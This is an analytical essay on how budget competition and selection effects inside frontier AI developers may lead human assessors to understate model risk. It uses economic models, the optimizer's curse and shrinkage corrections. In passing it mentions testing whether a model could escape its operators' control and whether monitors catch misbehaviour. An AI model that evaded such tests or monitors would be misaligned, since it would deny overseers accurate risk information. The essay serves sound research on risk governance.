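# Internal budget competition and optimistic risk reporting inside AI developers

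## How AI developers report risk and what their teams compete for

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a developer releases a new model, some of its employees test whether the model could do serious harm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by escaping its operators' control. They report their findings to executives, who decide whether to release the model and also which teams get computing capacity and staff. The testers may therefore belong to a team that could gain or lose resources because of what they report. The question is whether competition for those resources leads them to understate the risk.

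Here, a risk report is any internal statement of how dangerous a model is or how well its safeguards work. It can be one test result or a full safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The assessor is the person or team that produces the risk report, and the decision-maker is the executive, committee or board that uses it to allocate resources or approve a launch.

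### From training to release

Most of the large developers have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which risks the company tests for and what conditions must be met before it trains or releases a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines twelve of them. The frameworks differ considerably, but OpenAI has published enough for an outsider to follow one model through most of the process.

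A model starts in a research environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company statement from November 2026, gives the stages after training as use by the company's own employees and then release to outside users. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Before employees get the model, staff check whether it behaves as intended and whether automated monitors can catch it when it doesn't. Before the public gets it, they run more tests and review the alerts from internal use. Safety documentation may soon begin earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, though it treats full safety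 cases as something to build towards.

A specialist team does most of the testing. SiliconANGLE (2025) described OpenAI's job listing for a head of preparedness, who sits in the company's safety organisation and works across its research, policy and product teams. The role includes working out how a model could cause harm, running the tests, setting the risk thresholds and deciding when a model needs more safeguards. This is a lot of responsibility for one person, and it puts the assessor in regular contact with the people who want to release the model. A practical reason for this arrangement is that few people outside the company know the model well enough to test it.

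Some tests are automated and can be run on every important release, each with a preset score that signals a possibly dangerous capability. Others are slower and use human experts to attack the model, or laboratory studies to measure how much it really helps. The results of both depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show the most it can do. A tester who uses the customer version may get repeated refusals and learn little about what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore calls for testers to use a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks). Even then, the company treats a one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Weak elicitation thus mostly makes a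 model look less capable, and so safer, than it is.

OpenAI's assessors then write one document on the model's capabilities and, where these are high enough to matter, another on its safeguards. The second describes how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each type of harm, how well those safeguards work, the risk that remains, and any notable limitations in the information. An assessor who had too little time would say so under those limitations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, provides for a formal report on each covered model and for published details at launch, but the company may redact or summarise what it discloses. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows "whether negative findings were softened or withheld."

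An internal advisory group of senior staff then reads the reports. It can recommend launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "deployment decision protocols" for the rules that determine whether, how and on what conditions a system is released. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and is also responsible for resourcing the safety work. The board's safety committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testifying in court that the committee twice formally requested a delay.

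Some developers may not have all these steps. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median total was 18 percent. In most of the frameworks, they could not tell who held the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. These scores cover only what companies wrote down, and actual practice may be better or worse. OpenAI has also begun to give outsiders more access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) whose staff evaluate its models and safeguards.

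### Compute, staff and permission to launch

Compute, the processing capacity of a company's chips, is the easiest of the scarce resources to reason about. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of a single lab, divides it among three uses:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share that goes to capability research (training stronger models and testing better methods), s the share for safety research, and i the share that serves customers. Raising one share means lowering another. Gan assumes starting shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent, which are not measurements of any company. Gan also assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute behind it. Moving five points from capability research to safety would then double the safety share and slow capability research by only about 5 percent at first, since the square root of 45/50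 is roughly 0.95.

The trade may therefore be a small sacrifice for the company as a whole but look like a large one to the team that loses a tenth of its chips. Gan's model doesn't capture this difference because it has a single planner who sees everything. In practice, teams compete for resources by pitching projects and promising results, and the way they label those projects also affects what gets funded. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research and can advance capability itself. This leaves room for a team to describe its project under whichever heading has money.

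The compute shortage is real. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and stating that demand has historically exceeded capacity. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, OpenAI's president says there will not be enough compute in the world to satisfy demand. Safety testing draws on the same supply, because every test requires running the model, often many times.

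An executive can reassign chips quickly, but finding someone who understands both virology and language models takes much longer. Someone who can get the best performance from a model in a dangerous-capability test could also probably do the same for a product, so each expert study in a risk assessment takes time from people other teams want.

Launch approval is less like a budget, since one team can get it without another losing it. But reviewers have limited time, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could release better models more often than ever, which means more reports for them to read. Refusing approval also delays releases. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because it needed more time to meet safety standards, and the company acknowledges that asking for stronger evidence slows its releases, EconoTimes reported. A product team with a finished model gets no credit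 for months of work until its risk report is accepted.

Teams that report in their own interest can overstate risk as well as understate it, depending on who writes the report and what that team wants. A product team gains from a low risk estimate. A safety team may gain by making the danger look large if it is asking for more compute, or by making a safeguard look effective if it wants credit for building it.

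### What counts as optimistic

An optimistic report puts risk lower than the evidence available to the company warrants. A report can turn out to be wrong without being optimistic in this sense. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model built for long-running tasks, saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed, then paused access and wrote new tests. If nobody had grounds to expect those failures, the earlier assessment was only mistaken, but it was optimistic if someone had warned that the tests were too short for such a model and the assessment omitted the warning.

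An overly optimistic risk report can come about in three ways, only one of which involves dishonesty. Two of these are strategic exaggeration and sincere optimism. In strategic exaggeration, an assessor knowingly slants the report to win resources or approval, for example by writing that a safeguard will fail against one attack in ten when they think it will fail against one in five. In sincere optimism, the assessor also writes one in ten but believes it, perhaps because they helped build the safeguard or have spent a year among colleagues who are sure it works.

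The selection effect can occur even when no individual's judgement is biased. Suppose three teams each offer a safeguard that actually fails against 10 percent of attacks, and honest but noisy tests give failure rates of 6, 10 and 14 percent. The company adopts the safeguard that scored 6 percent and reports that figure. The tests were right on average, but the decision-maker received a figure that was too low because the company selected the lowest result.

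The three causes leave different evidence. A message in which an assessor gives a colleague a worse figure than the one in the report points to strategic exaggeration. Sincere optimists report what they believe, so their bias would have to be found in outcomes or independent tests that repeatedly turn out worse than the same assessor predicted. Detecting the selection effect requires looking at the rejected proposals too. If estimates were about right across all proposals and too optimistic only among the winners, the selection caused the bias. The distinction matters in practice because punishing liars does nothing about sincere optimism or the selection effect.

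### Rivals outside the company and rivals inside it

A developer may hurry because its competitors are about to launch. This race pressure on the whole company can lead to thin testing, hopeful reports and impatience with bad news, the same symptoms that competition between teams can produce, even in a company with no internal rivalry. Gan's model represents the rival only as a twelve-month limit on how far any capability may slip, and that limit by itself restricts how much safety the planner can gain by delaying.

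Stelling and colleagues found that several developers' rules define risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. OpenAI, for example, allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first meet certain conditions, including publicly acknowledging the change.

Separating the effects of internal budget competition from those of race pressure requires a comparison in which only one of them varies. Teams inside the same company in the same month face the same rivals. If assessors whose own budget depends on a launch report lower risk than assessors on fixed budgets who test the same model, race pressure cannot explain the gap. A company could also fix a testing budget in advance, so that other teams cannot take it, and see whether its risk reports change while the market stays the same.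 It would be evidence of race pressure if reports across the whole company became more optimistic after a competitor's release, even those from assessors with no internal stake. No developer appears to have published either kind of data, so most accounts of an AI company cutting corners fit both explanations.

The causes probably also reinforce each other. Brockman suggested that if the leading labs keep improving at about the same pace, the one with the most compute will win. An executive who believes that has a strong reason to ration compute tightly inside the company and favour the teams that promise the fastest progress.

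### Accurate reports and bad decisions

A company can also make a bad decision after receiving a sound report. Anthropic's rules separate the report from the decision unusually clearly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's published Risk Reports let it signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. If proceeding were a mistake in that case, the report would not have caused it.

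Episodes from inside AI companies therefore need sorting before they can count for or against the idea that team competition distorts risk reports. There are four kinds:

- A report was slanted: an assessor shaded a figure, dropped a finding or described a weak safeguard as a strong one.
- Testing was cut: the assessors had less time or did less work than the question needed.
- Resources were withheld: a safety team did not get the compute or the people it had asked for, or that the company had promised.
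- A warning was overruled: the decision-maker heard the bad news and went ahead.

Only the first kind is direct evidence of optimistic reporting, and it can be hard to tell which kind an episode is. In 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of preparedness at the time, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance." Shorter reviews are a cut in testing if staff dropped checks that mattered, but the number of days doesn't show whether they did or whether software now does the same checks faster. The second and third kinds can also turn into the first. When assessors get too little compute, they elicit the model's capabilities poorly, the model scores low, and executives receive a reassuring figure. The report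 is still honest if the assessors disclose how limited the test was, but it is optimistic if they knowingly leave that out, even though every number in it is correct.

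## Why teams competing for a fixed budget exaggerate

Economists have a theory of why an employee might knowingly slant a report. They developed it for company divisions bidding for capital, but it applies whenever a decision-maker controls something that people want and depends on those same people for information. Executives at an AI developer are in that position when they divide up compute or decide on a launch.

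### Influence activities

In a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analyse how employees try to sway such decisions. Economists call this influence activity. Employees may distort what they report, keep information from head office, or spend working hours finding out what is on the agenda and how it affects them. The company loses that time and makes worse decisions because it has worse information. Any rules it adopts to limit lobbying also do some harm, as when it promotes by seniority and passes over someone junior who would do the job better.

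Teams would have less reason to exaggerate if executives ignored anyone with a stake in the outcome. Milgrom and Roberts argue that executives can't credibly promise to do this, because a report with useful information is worth acting on once it arrives. Suppose an executive announces that compute shares will stay fixed all year. In March, one team shows that it is close to a breakthrough, and the executive moves some chips to it. The following March, several teams will exaggerate how close they are to a breakthrough to get more chips.

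Executives can instead change which information they rely on. *Influence and inefficiency in the internal capital market* (Wulf, 2009) models a head office that receives private signals, which division managers can distort, and public signals, which are noisy but undistorted. Where managers own shares, and so bear part of the loss from distortion, head office may commit to giving the private signals less weight than their content would justify. In a risk assessment, the private signal might be an expert team's judgement of a safeguard, and the public one an automated score that any colleague can reproduce. Relying more on the score makes lobbying less useful, but it discards whatever the experts know that the score doesn't measure.

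### Ozbas's model

None of this explains why competition should make matters worse. Ozbas (2003), in *Integration, Organizational Processes and Allocation of Resources*, gives an answer that depends on the number of rivals. Managers in the model want as much money as possible and prefer to spend it on profitable projects, so a manager's payoff is the budget received multiplied by the project's return. The game runs as follows:

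1. Each manager is good or bad, and knows which. Bad managers only ever have bad projects, while good managers have a good project some of the time.
2. Each manager tells head office that the project's return is "high" or "low". Head office cannot check.
3. Head office splits the budget equally among the managers who said "high". If nobody did, everyone gets an equal share.
4. The results come in, and head office revises its opinion of each manager. A manager who said "high" and produced a low return now looks like a bad one.
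5. Everyone gets a new project and the game repeats once. All the managers now say "high", since they have no later reputation to protect, so head office ignores the statements and divides the money among those it thinks most likely to be good.

An honest manager with a bad project gets money in the first round only if every rival also says "low", and then has to share it. To simplify, suppose each rival independently says "high" half the time. The honest manager then has a 50 percent chance of getting anything against one rival, 25 percent against two and 6.25 percent against four.

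The loss of reputation weighs against this, and illustrative numbers show how the two compare. Suppose 80 percent of managers are good, and a good manager has a good project a quarter of the time. Good projects return 2.0 for each unit invested and bad ones 1.2, and managers value second-round payoffs at 90 percent of first-round ones. A good manager's next project returns 1.4 on average, which is worth 1.26 today. That is slightly more than the 1.2 available from a bad project now, so a good manager with a bad project would rather have money later.

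With one rival, a manager who falsely reports "high" gains half the budget now and loses half the budget in the second round, whoever the rival is. A good manager would gain 0.60 and lose 0.63 by lying, so being honest is slightly better. A bad manager has no better project coming in the second round, so lying gains 0.60 and loses only 0.54, and the bad manager lies.

With two rivals, the gain from lying no longer equals the loss. If other good managers are honest, a false "high" gains a good manager about 53 percent of the first budget on average, a gain worth 0.64, and loses only 40 percent of the second, a loss worth about 0.50. Good managers with bad projects therefore start to lie, but not every time, because as more of them lie, each lie brings in less money and an honest reputation becomes more valuable. By Ozbas's formula, they settle at lying about 28 percent of the time in this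 example. That rises only to about 31 percent when the number of rivals becomes very large, so nearly all the damage here comes from adding the second rival.

The result holds only if good managers are common enough and good projects rare enough. If only half the managers in the example were good, the good ones would stay honest against two rivals. The temptation to exaggerate is greatest when colleagues are mostly honest, because one false "high" among several truthful "lows" wins the whole budget.

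How far this carries over to risk reports depends mainly on step 4. Ozbas assumes that head office eventually sees every result, even for projects it didn't fund. The returns on business projects do tend to become known. Ozbas quotes a remark that the management scholar Joseph Bower collected in interviews: "We're making 5% on all those 35% projects." A safeguard against a rare attack is different, because the attack may not come before the team has moved on to the next model. If nobody is likely to find out, the reputational penalty shrinks and lying can benefit a team even when it has only one rival. However, executives at an AI developer usually know more about the work than Ozbas's head office does, and colleagues can sometimes repeat a test.

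People may also dislike lying, which Ozbas leaves out. In an experiment by Brüggen and Luft (2011), *Capital rationing, competition, and misrepresentation in budget forecasts*, three participants each proposed a project to a fourth, who had enough money to fund one, two or all three. Misrepresentation was highest when there was money for two. This fits the idea that people weigh their discomfort at lying against the chance that the lie will win them funding, which is low when only one project can be funded. The result is a reason to doubt that the tightest budgets produce the worst reports, though it doesn't directly contradict Ozbas, because the experiment varied the money and kept the number of rivals the same.

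### Which way the bias runs

In the model, a "high" statement is the one that wins resources. For a product team that is a low risk estimate, but for a safety team bidding for staff it may be a high one.

An armed service likewise gains from a serious threat, and Milgrom and Roberts use military spending as their example of distortion that a decision-maker can't undo. The US Congress has to rely on the military for information and knows that the military may slant it. But rivalry between the services, individual ambition and real concern for national security all produce the same request, so Congress can't tell which one is behind it. A safety team's alarming estimate raises the same difficulty, and it may be correct.

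Performance targets also give teams a reason to sound pessimistic. If executives will judge a team by whether its safeguard blocks the promised share of attacks, a team that expects to block 90 percent is safer promising 80. It may also ask for more compute than the job needs. Antle and Eppen (1985), in *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, use the term "organisational slack" for resources beyond the minimum needed. They attribute both this slack and head office's rationing of funds to the private information that people inside a firm hold.

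A safety team can have an incentive to overstate both a model's danger, to get more staff, and the strength of its own safeguards, to get credit for them. Suppose a model without safeguards would enable serious misuse in 20 percent of determined attempts, and the safeguards stop 90 percent of those. The remaining risk is 2 percent. The team might instead report 40 percent and 95 percent, which also leaves a remaining risk of 2 percent. Decisions based only on the remaining risk would be unaffected, but executives would overestimate how much the risk would rise if the safeguards failed.

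Whether competition for resources leads to optimistic risk reports therefore depends on what a team is competing for. The theory predicts optimism most clearly when a team wants launch approval and also supplies the evidence for that decision. When a safety team requests budget, the same theory predicts alarming reports instead.

### Decision-makers who expect exaggeration

Executives have usually written such reports earlier in their careers and know the incentives. If they discount what they read, exaggerating might seem pointless.

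Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, shows why exaggeration can continue even when it fools nobody. Managers of publicly traded companies can raise this year's earnings at the expense of later ones, for example by spending less on keeping clients. Investors can't see this happening, but they understand the incentive and subtract the right amount from reported earnings. Managers keep doing it because investors would subtract that amount from an honest company's earnings too. Economists call this signal jamming.

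A team reporting on a safeguard could fall into the same trap. Suppose every team adds ten points to its score, and executives know it. A team whose safeguard blocks 80 percent of attacks reports 90, and executives read it as 80. If the team reported 80, executives would read it as 70. So the team reports 90, perhaps after spending a week tuning the safeguard to the particular attacks in the test. The executives end up with the right figure, but any time spent on that tuning is wasted. In Stein's model, managers inflate more when they care more about the current share price and when investors read more into current earnings. By analogy, teams should inflate a score more when it alone decides a launch than when it is one of many.

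Discounting works here because everyone inflates by the same known amount, but in Ozbas's model people don't all inflate by the same amount. With one rival and the numbers above, half of all "high" statements are true and the other half come from bad managers. With two rivals, the true share falls to about 35 percent. Head office knows this, and its expectations are correct on average, but it can't tell which statements are true. An executive in the same position would know that some safeguards were weaker than reported, but not which ones to fix.

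A written report also has more than one reader. An executive who has worked with a team for years may know how much to discount its claims, while a board member or regulator reading the same page may not. An optimistic report can therefore mislead other readers even if its first reader corrects for the optimism.

### Evidence that others can check

The managers in Ozbas's model can say anything, but assessors often have to produce test results, which a team may be able to hide but not falsify. Economic theory gives more reason to hope for honest reporting in this case.

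*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that could hold anything from no apples to a hundred. The seller can't lie but can be vague. If the seller announces "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller announces nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, and so might as well reveal the number.

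The argument that a seller will disclose everything depends on buyers knowing that the seller has the information. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product. If the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer assumes the worst, so the salesman discloses everything. In a version where the buyer can't detect omissions, the salesman reports the favourable data and withholds the rest.

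Suppose a safety team attacks a safeguard in twelve ways, the safeguard holds against eight, and the team reports only those eight. An executive who knows there were twelve tests will treat the four missing results as failures, but one who doesn't will think the safeguard passed every test. Both situations are likely to occur at the same AI developer. Executives know which automated tests run on every major release, so they would notice a missing score. They are much less likely to know how many exploratory attacks an expert made, or how many settings someone tried before recording a result. A team can also avoid having a bad result to conceal by never running the test.

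Grossman also limits the argument to statements that are easy to communicate and check. He contrasts them with a doctor's contribution to research on ulcers, which a patient might need four years of medical training to appreciate. An executive reading about a laboratory study of biological risk may be more like that patient than like someone counting apples.

If teams can't hide results, competition can even improve the evidence. Boleslavsky and Cotton (2015), in *Limited Capacity in Project Selection*, study two teams that each design a test of their own proposal before knowing how it will come out. The funder sees both the design and the result. Suppose 30 percent of proposals are good, and the funder accepts any that is at least 50 percent likely to be good. If there is enough money for both proposals, a team can choose a lenient test that passes every good proposal and three in seven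 of the bad ones. Out of a hundred proposals, 30 good and 30 bad would pass, so a proposal that passes is exactly 50 percent likely to be good, and the funder accepts it. If there is money for only one proposal, a team with a lenient test risks losing to a rival with a stricter one, so both teams produce more informative evidence. The funder is then better off than with money for both, unless both proposals looked very promising from the start.

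Boleslavsky and Cotton's result is less encouraging for launches than for budgets. Launch approvals aren't rationed in the same way, so each team needs just enough evidence to win approval. Teams competing for scarce compute are in the contest Boleslavsky and Cotton describe, but only if they can't quietly drop a test that went badly.

Laux (2005), in *On the Value of Influence Activities for Capital Budgeting*, argues that lobbying can help head office choose projects. A manager who must prepare long presentations and detailed analyses to get a project approved will do so only if the project seems worth the effort, and will want to find out first whether it is. The manager's willingness to do the work is then evidence of the project's quality. But Laux assumes that managers benefit more from better projects. A product team may benefit from a launch almost as much when a safeguard has a rare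 flaw as when it has none. Demanding more paperwork would then identify the teams that most want to launch, which is a poor guide to whose model is safest.

### Fixing part of the budget in advance

Executives who can't ignore lobbying or always see through it can reduce what teams stand to gain from it. *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, a 1987 paper by Milgrom, recommends limiting decision-makers' discretion, especially over choices that matter a lot to the employees concerned but little to the organisation. Powell similarly argues in *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* that rigid practices which look inefficient can be the best response to influence activities. Milgrom's recommendation fits compute imperfectly, because the allocation of compute matters to the company as well as to the teams, and a fixed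 allocation can leave chips with the wrong teams.

Ozbas works out how much rigidity honesty requires when two managers compete. Head office divides part of the budget before anyone makes a statement and lets them compete for the rest. A lie then wins less money, and it also puts at risk the guaranteed share in the second round, which head office keeps for managers who haven't misled it. Every manager tells the truth in the first round as long as the contested share of the budget is no larger than

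δ(1 − βμ)

where δ is the weight managers give to the second round, β the share of managers who are good, and μ the chance that a good manager has a good project. With the numbers used above, this is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.25), or 72 percent. Fixing 28 percent of the budget in advance is enough to make even the bad managers honest.

When managers report honestly, head office knows which project is better but can move less money to it. In this example, that leaves the company worse off by about 2.5 percent of one round's budget than if it had tolerated the lies. Limiting how much money head office can move works better when good managers are less common and managers care enough about the future.

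A company choosing between two products might reasonably prefer a flexible budget, even with the lies it encourages. The case for a ring-fenced safety budget is stronger. In Ozbas's model, true statements matter only because they affect where the money goes, but executives also need true risk reports to decide whether to launch.

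## How choosing among honest estimates still favours optimistic ones

Even if fixed budgets made every team honest, the selection effect would still tend to make the risk estimates that executives act on too low. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

### The optimizer's curse

Consider a company with several versions of a model and, for each, a risk estimate that is right on average. It picks the version with the lowest estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that the winning estimate will be too favourable on average. Restated for risk, the proof compares the chosen version with the one that is truly safest:

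estimate(chosen) − risk(chosen) ≤ estimate(safest) − risk(safest)

This inequality always holds, because the chosen version has the lowest estimate and the safest version has the lowest true risk. The right-hand side averages zero because each estimate is right on average, so the left-hand side averages zero or less. It averages below zero if errors in the estimates ever change which version is chosen.

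In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, all the options are equally good and the errors in the estimates are independent and follow a bell curve. The best-looking of two options then appears, on average, 0.56 standard deviations better than it is (a standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical error). The figure is 0.85 for three options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For thirty options it is about two, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

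The bias is largest when the options are equally good. When three options lie one standard deviation apart, the company picks the best one 73 percent of the time and the bias falls to 0.54. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for this case because of a simulation error. *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes the error and shows that the bias shrinks more slowly than first reported as the gaps between options widen.

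Shared errors also weaken the curse. If two estimates always err in the same direction by the same amount, choosing between them adds no bias. Risk estimates for related models probably share many errors, because the same people test them with the same attacks. But the estimates can still all be too optimistic, because an attack nobody thought of makes every model look safer than it is.

A company can choose well despite the curse. As the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the mistake is to take the winner's estimate at face value. If all the estimates are equally precise, the option with the lowest estimated risk is still the best bet. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise separates finding the best option from estimating how good it is. An executive dividing up a budget may need only the ranking, but one deciding on a launch needs to know how dangerous the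 chosen model is, and the curse distorts that estimate.

### Approval by threshold

A company is also selecting when it approves any model whose estimated risk falls below a limit. In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) analyse this kind of selection for transport projects. They show that even when forecasts are right on average across all proposals, the approved projects turn out worse than forecast on average. A stricter approval threshold widens this gap but also makes the approved projects better, so selecting on noisy forecasts is still better than choosing at random.

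Invented numbers show how this could work for AI models. Say the median risk of some serious harm among comparable models is 1 in 100. Count risks in powers of ten, and let the true risks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, so that about two-thirds of models lie between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The estimates have errors of the same size. Two possible limits then give these results, with averages taken on the power-of-ten scale:

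| Limit on estimated risk | Models approved | Average estimate among them | Average true risk among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 24% | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 820 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 1 in 44,000 | 1 in 2,100 |

The models approved under the stricter limit are safer, but the gap between their reported and actual risk grows from about eightfold to about twentyfold. Under the looser limit, 55 percent of approved models are riskier than the limit allows, although every assessor was honest and right on average.

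### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before seeing it. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme estimates back towards the middle. On the power-of-ten scale, the corrected estimate is

m + b(y − m), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here m is the median for comparable models, y the reported risk, τ the spread of true risks among those models, and s the size of the estimate's error. When the test is precise, b is close to 1 and the answer is close to y, but as the test gets noisier, b falls towards 0 and the answer moves towards m.

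With the numbers above, m is −2 and both τ and s are 1, so b is one half. A reported risk of 1 in 1,000 has a y of −3, and the corrected median is −2.5, or about 1 in 316. The true risk could easily be ten times higher or lower than that median, and it has about a 76 percent chance of being higher than the reported 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1.2 percent, more than ten times the reported risk, because a few of the models that get such a report are far more dangerous than the rest. For the corrected median to be 1 in 1,000, the reported risk would have to be 1 in 10,000.

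The corrected median depends heavily on the quality of the test. It would be 1 in 158 if the error were twice the spread, and 1 in 631 if the error were half the spread.

Software developers already make this kind of correction. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that improves the prompts given to an AI model by testing variants and keeping the winners. The winners' measured gains added up to 29.4 percent, which the paper treats as too optimistic and shrinks. The correction was substantial because the measurement noise was larger than the spread of true effects. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) presents a version developed at Meta for the experiments that the company uses to decide on product launches.

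The formula is much harder to apply to catastrophic risk. It assumes bell curves on the power-of-ten scale, errors that average zero and don't depend on the true risk, and known values for m, τ and s. Ben-Haim objects to the remedy in general, asking where such distributions are supposed to come from. Meta can estimate them from many past experiments, but an AI developer has released few comparable models and never observes the true probability of a disaster that hasn't happened. Each new model is also more capable than the last, so a median taken from older models may be too low. A team that wants a launch can also be just as optimistic in choosing which models to count as comparable.

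Mudd and colleagues also designed their method to leave very extreme results almost unchanged, so that it doesn't shrink the estimate for a real breakthrough. That would be risky for safety tests, because an extremely low risk estimate may be more likely to come from a broken test than from an extremely safe model.

### More tests, more models, more analysts

The worked correction assumes one test per model. With the same test error as before, a model with a true risk of 1 in 316 has a 31 percent chance of passing one test against a limit of 1 in 1,000. That chance rises to 67 percent if the team may test the model three times and submit the best result, but falls to 19 percent if the team has to average the three results. Extra tests therefore help only when the company counts all of them. Similarly, Mudd and colleagues say that ordinary shrinkage is enough when each experiment tests a different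 product change, but not when a company tests one change repeatedly and estimates its effect only from the tests that passed.

A team whose model is slightly too risky also benefits from less precise testing, even if nobody on the team realises it. In the example, halving the error would cut the model's chance of passing a single test from 31 percent to 16 percent.

Developers also choose among candidate models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. The highest of the variants' scores is too high on average, even if all the variants are identical, because each score depends on a limited number of votes. These scores measured users' preferences, not risk, but a developer that picked its release candidate by the best safety score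 would get the same bias.

The same thing happens when several analysts assess one model and executives rely on the most reassuring of them. If the true risk is 1 in 100 and each analyst's error has a standard deviation of one power of ten, the lowest of three independent estimates will typically be about 1 in 700, and the lowest of ten about 1 in 3,500. The executives may sincerely think they picked the best argument.

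The effect grows stronger as more proposals compete for each slot. Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated this using 461 proposed Swedish road and rail projects, duplicated to make a larger pool. They treated the official figures as the truth and added random errors with a standard deviation of 40 percent. When only a tenth of the proposals won funding, the winners' costs were underestimated by almost 40 percent and their benefits overestimated by almost 30 percent. The bias rose quickly as the funded share fell further. Jørgensen's *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects* describes the same mechanism in software, where a proposal that underestimates the work is more likely to be accepted.

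The selection effect responds to added rivals differently from deliberate exaggeration. In the worked example of Ozbas's model, adding the second rival accounted for nearly all the extra lying. The selection effect keeps growing with each additional proposal, though by less each time.

### Sincere optimism

So far the estimates have been assumed to be right on average before anyone chooses among them. Often they aren't, even though the people who made them believe them.

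One cause is the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar projects usually do. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo trace overly optimistic forecasts to an "inside view". Forecasters treat the case as unique, predict from the plan, and neglect the results of similar past cases. In the shrinkage formula, they leave out m. An assessor might list every attack they can think of, find a safeguard against each one, and conclude that the risk is low, without checking how often earlier safeguards failed despite equally convincing arguments for them.

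In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman describes a colleague who compared their team with others and judged its prospects slightly worse than an already grim baseline. The comparison proved remarkably accurate, which Kahneman calls a fluke. He claims only that forecasting from comparable past cases gives a rough idea of where the answer lies, and may show that the inside view, a forecast based on the project's own details, isn't even close.

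A team with no rivals can also take the inside view, so competition isn't needed to explain it. Motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence less strictly when it supports the conclusion one wants, depends more on what people stand to gain. An assessor who hopes for a launch may look for a bug when a test result is alarming but accept a reassuring result without checking. Each check is reasonable, since tests do have bugs. But if the assessor reruns every test that comes out worse than the truth and keeps only the second result, then with errors of one power of ten, the reported risk will be about 2.5 times too low on average, even though the assessor never reported a number they disbelieved.

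Promotion can spread optimism through a company. An optimistic manager launches models that a cautious one would hold back, and usually nothing goes wrong. If each launch carries a 1 in 50 chance of a serious accident, a manager has an 82 percent chance of getting through ten launches without one. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance is 99 percent. Ten launches without an accident are therefore weak evidence of good judgement, but they look impressive beside a cautious colleague's three. A company that promotes on such records will fill its senior posts with optimists who happened to avoid an accident, and they will then decide which risk reports sound reasonable. How far AI developers promote in this way is unknown.

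### What each cause predicts

The causes call for different remedies, and they can be told apart by which estimates turn out too low:

| Cause | Estimates that are too low | What makes it worse | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic exaggeration | Those of teams with something to gain, but not their private estimates | Bigger rewards, less chance of discovery | Penalties for lying, fixed budgets |
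| Inside view | Those of most teams, including teams with nothing to gain | Unfamiliar work, no record of past forecasts | Comparison with past cases |
| Motivated reasoning | Those of teams with something to gain, including their private estimates | Bigger rewards, ambiguous evidence | Assessors with no stake, rules for rechecking set in advance |
| Selection effect | Those of approved proposals only | Noisy tests, more proposals per slot, stricter limits | More precise tests, shrinkage, a fresh test after the choice |

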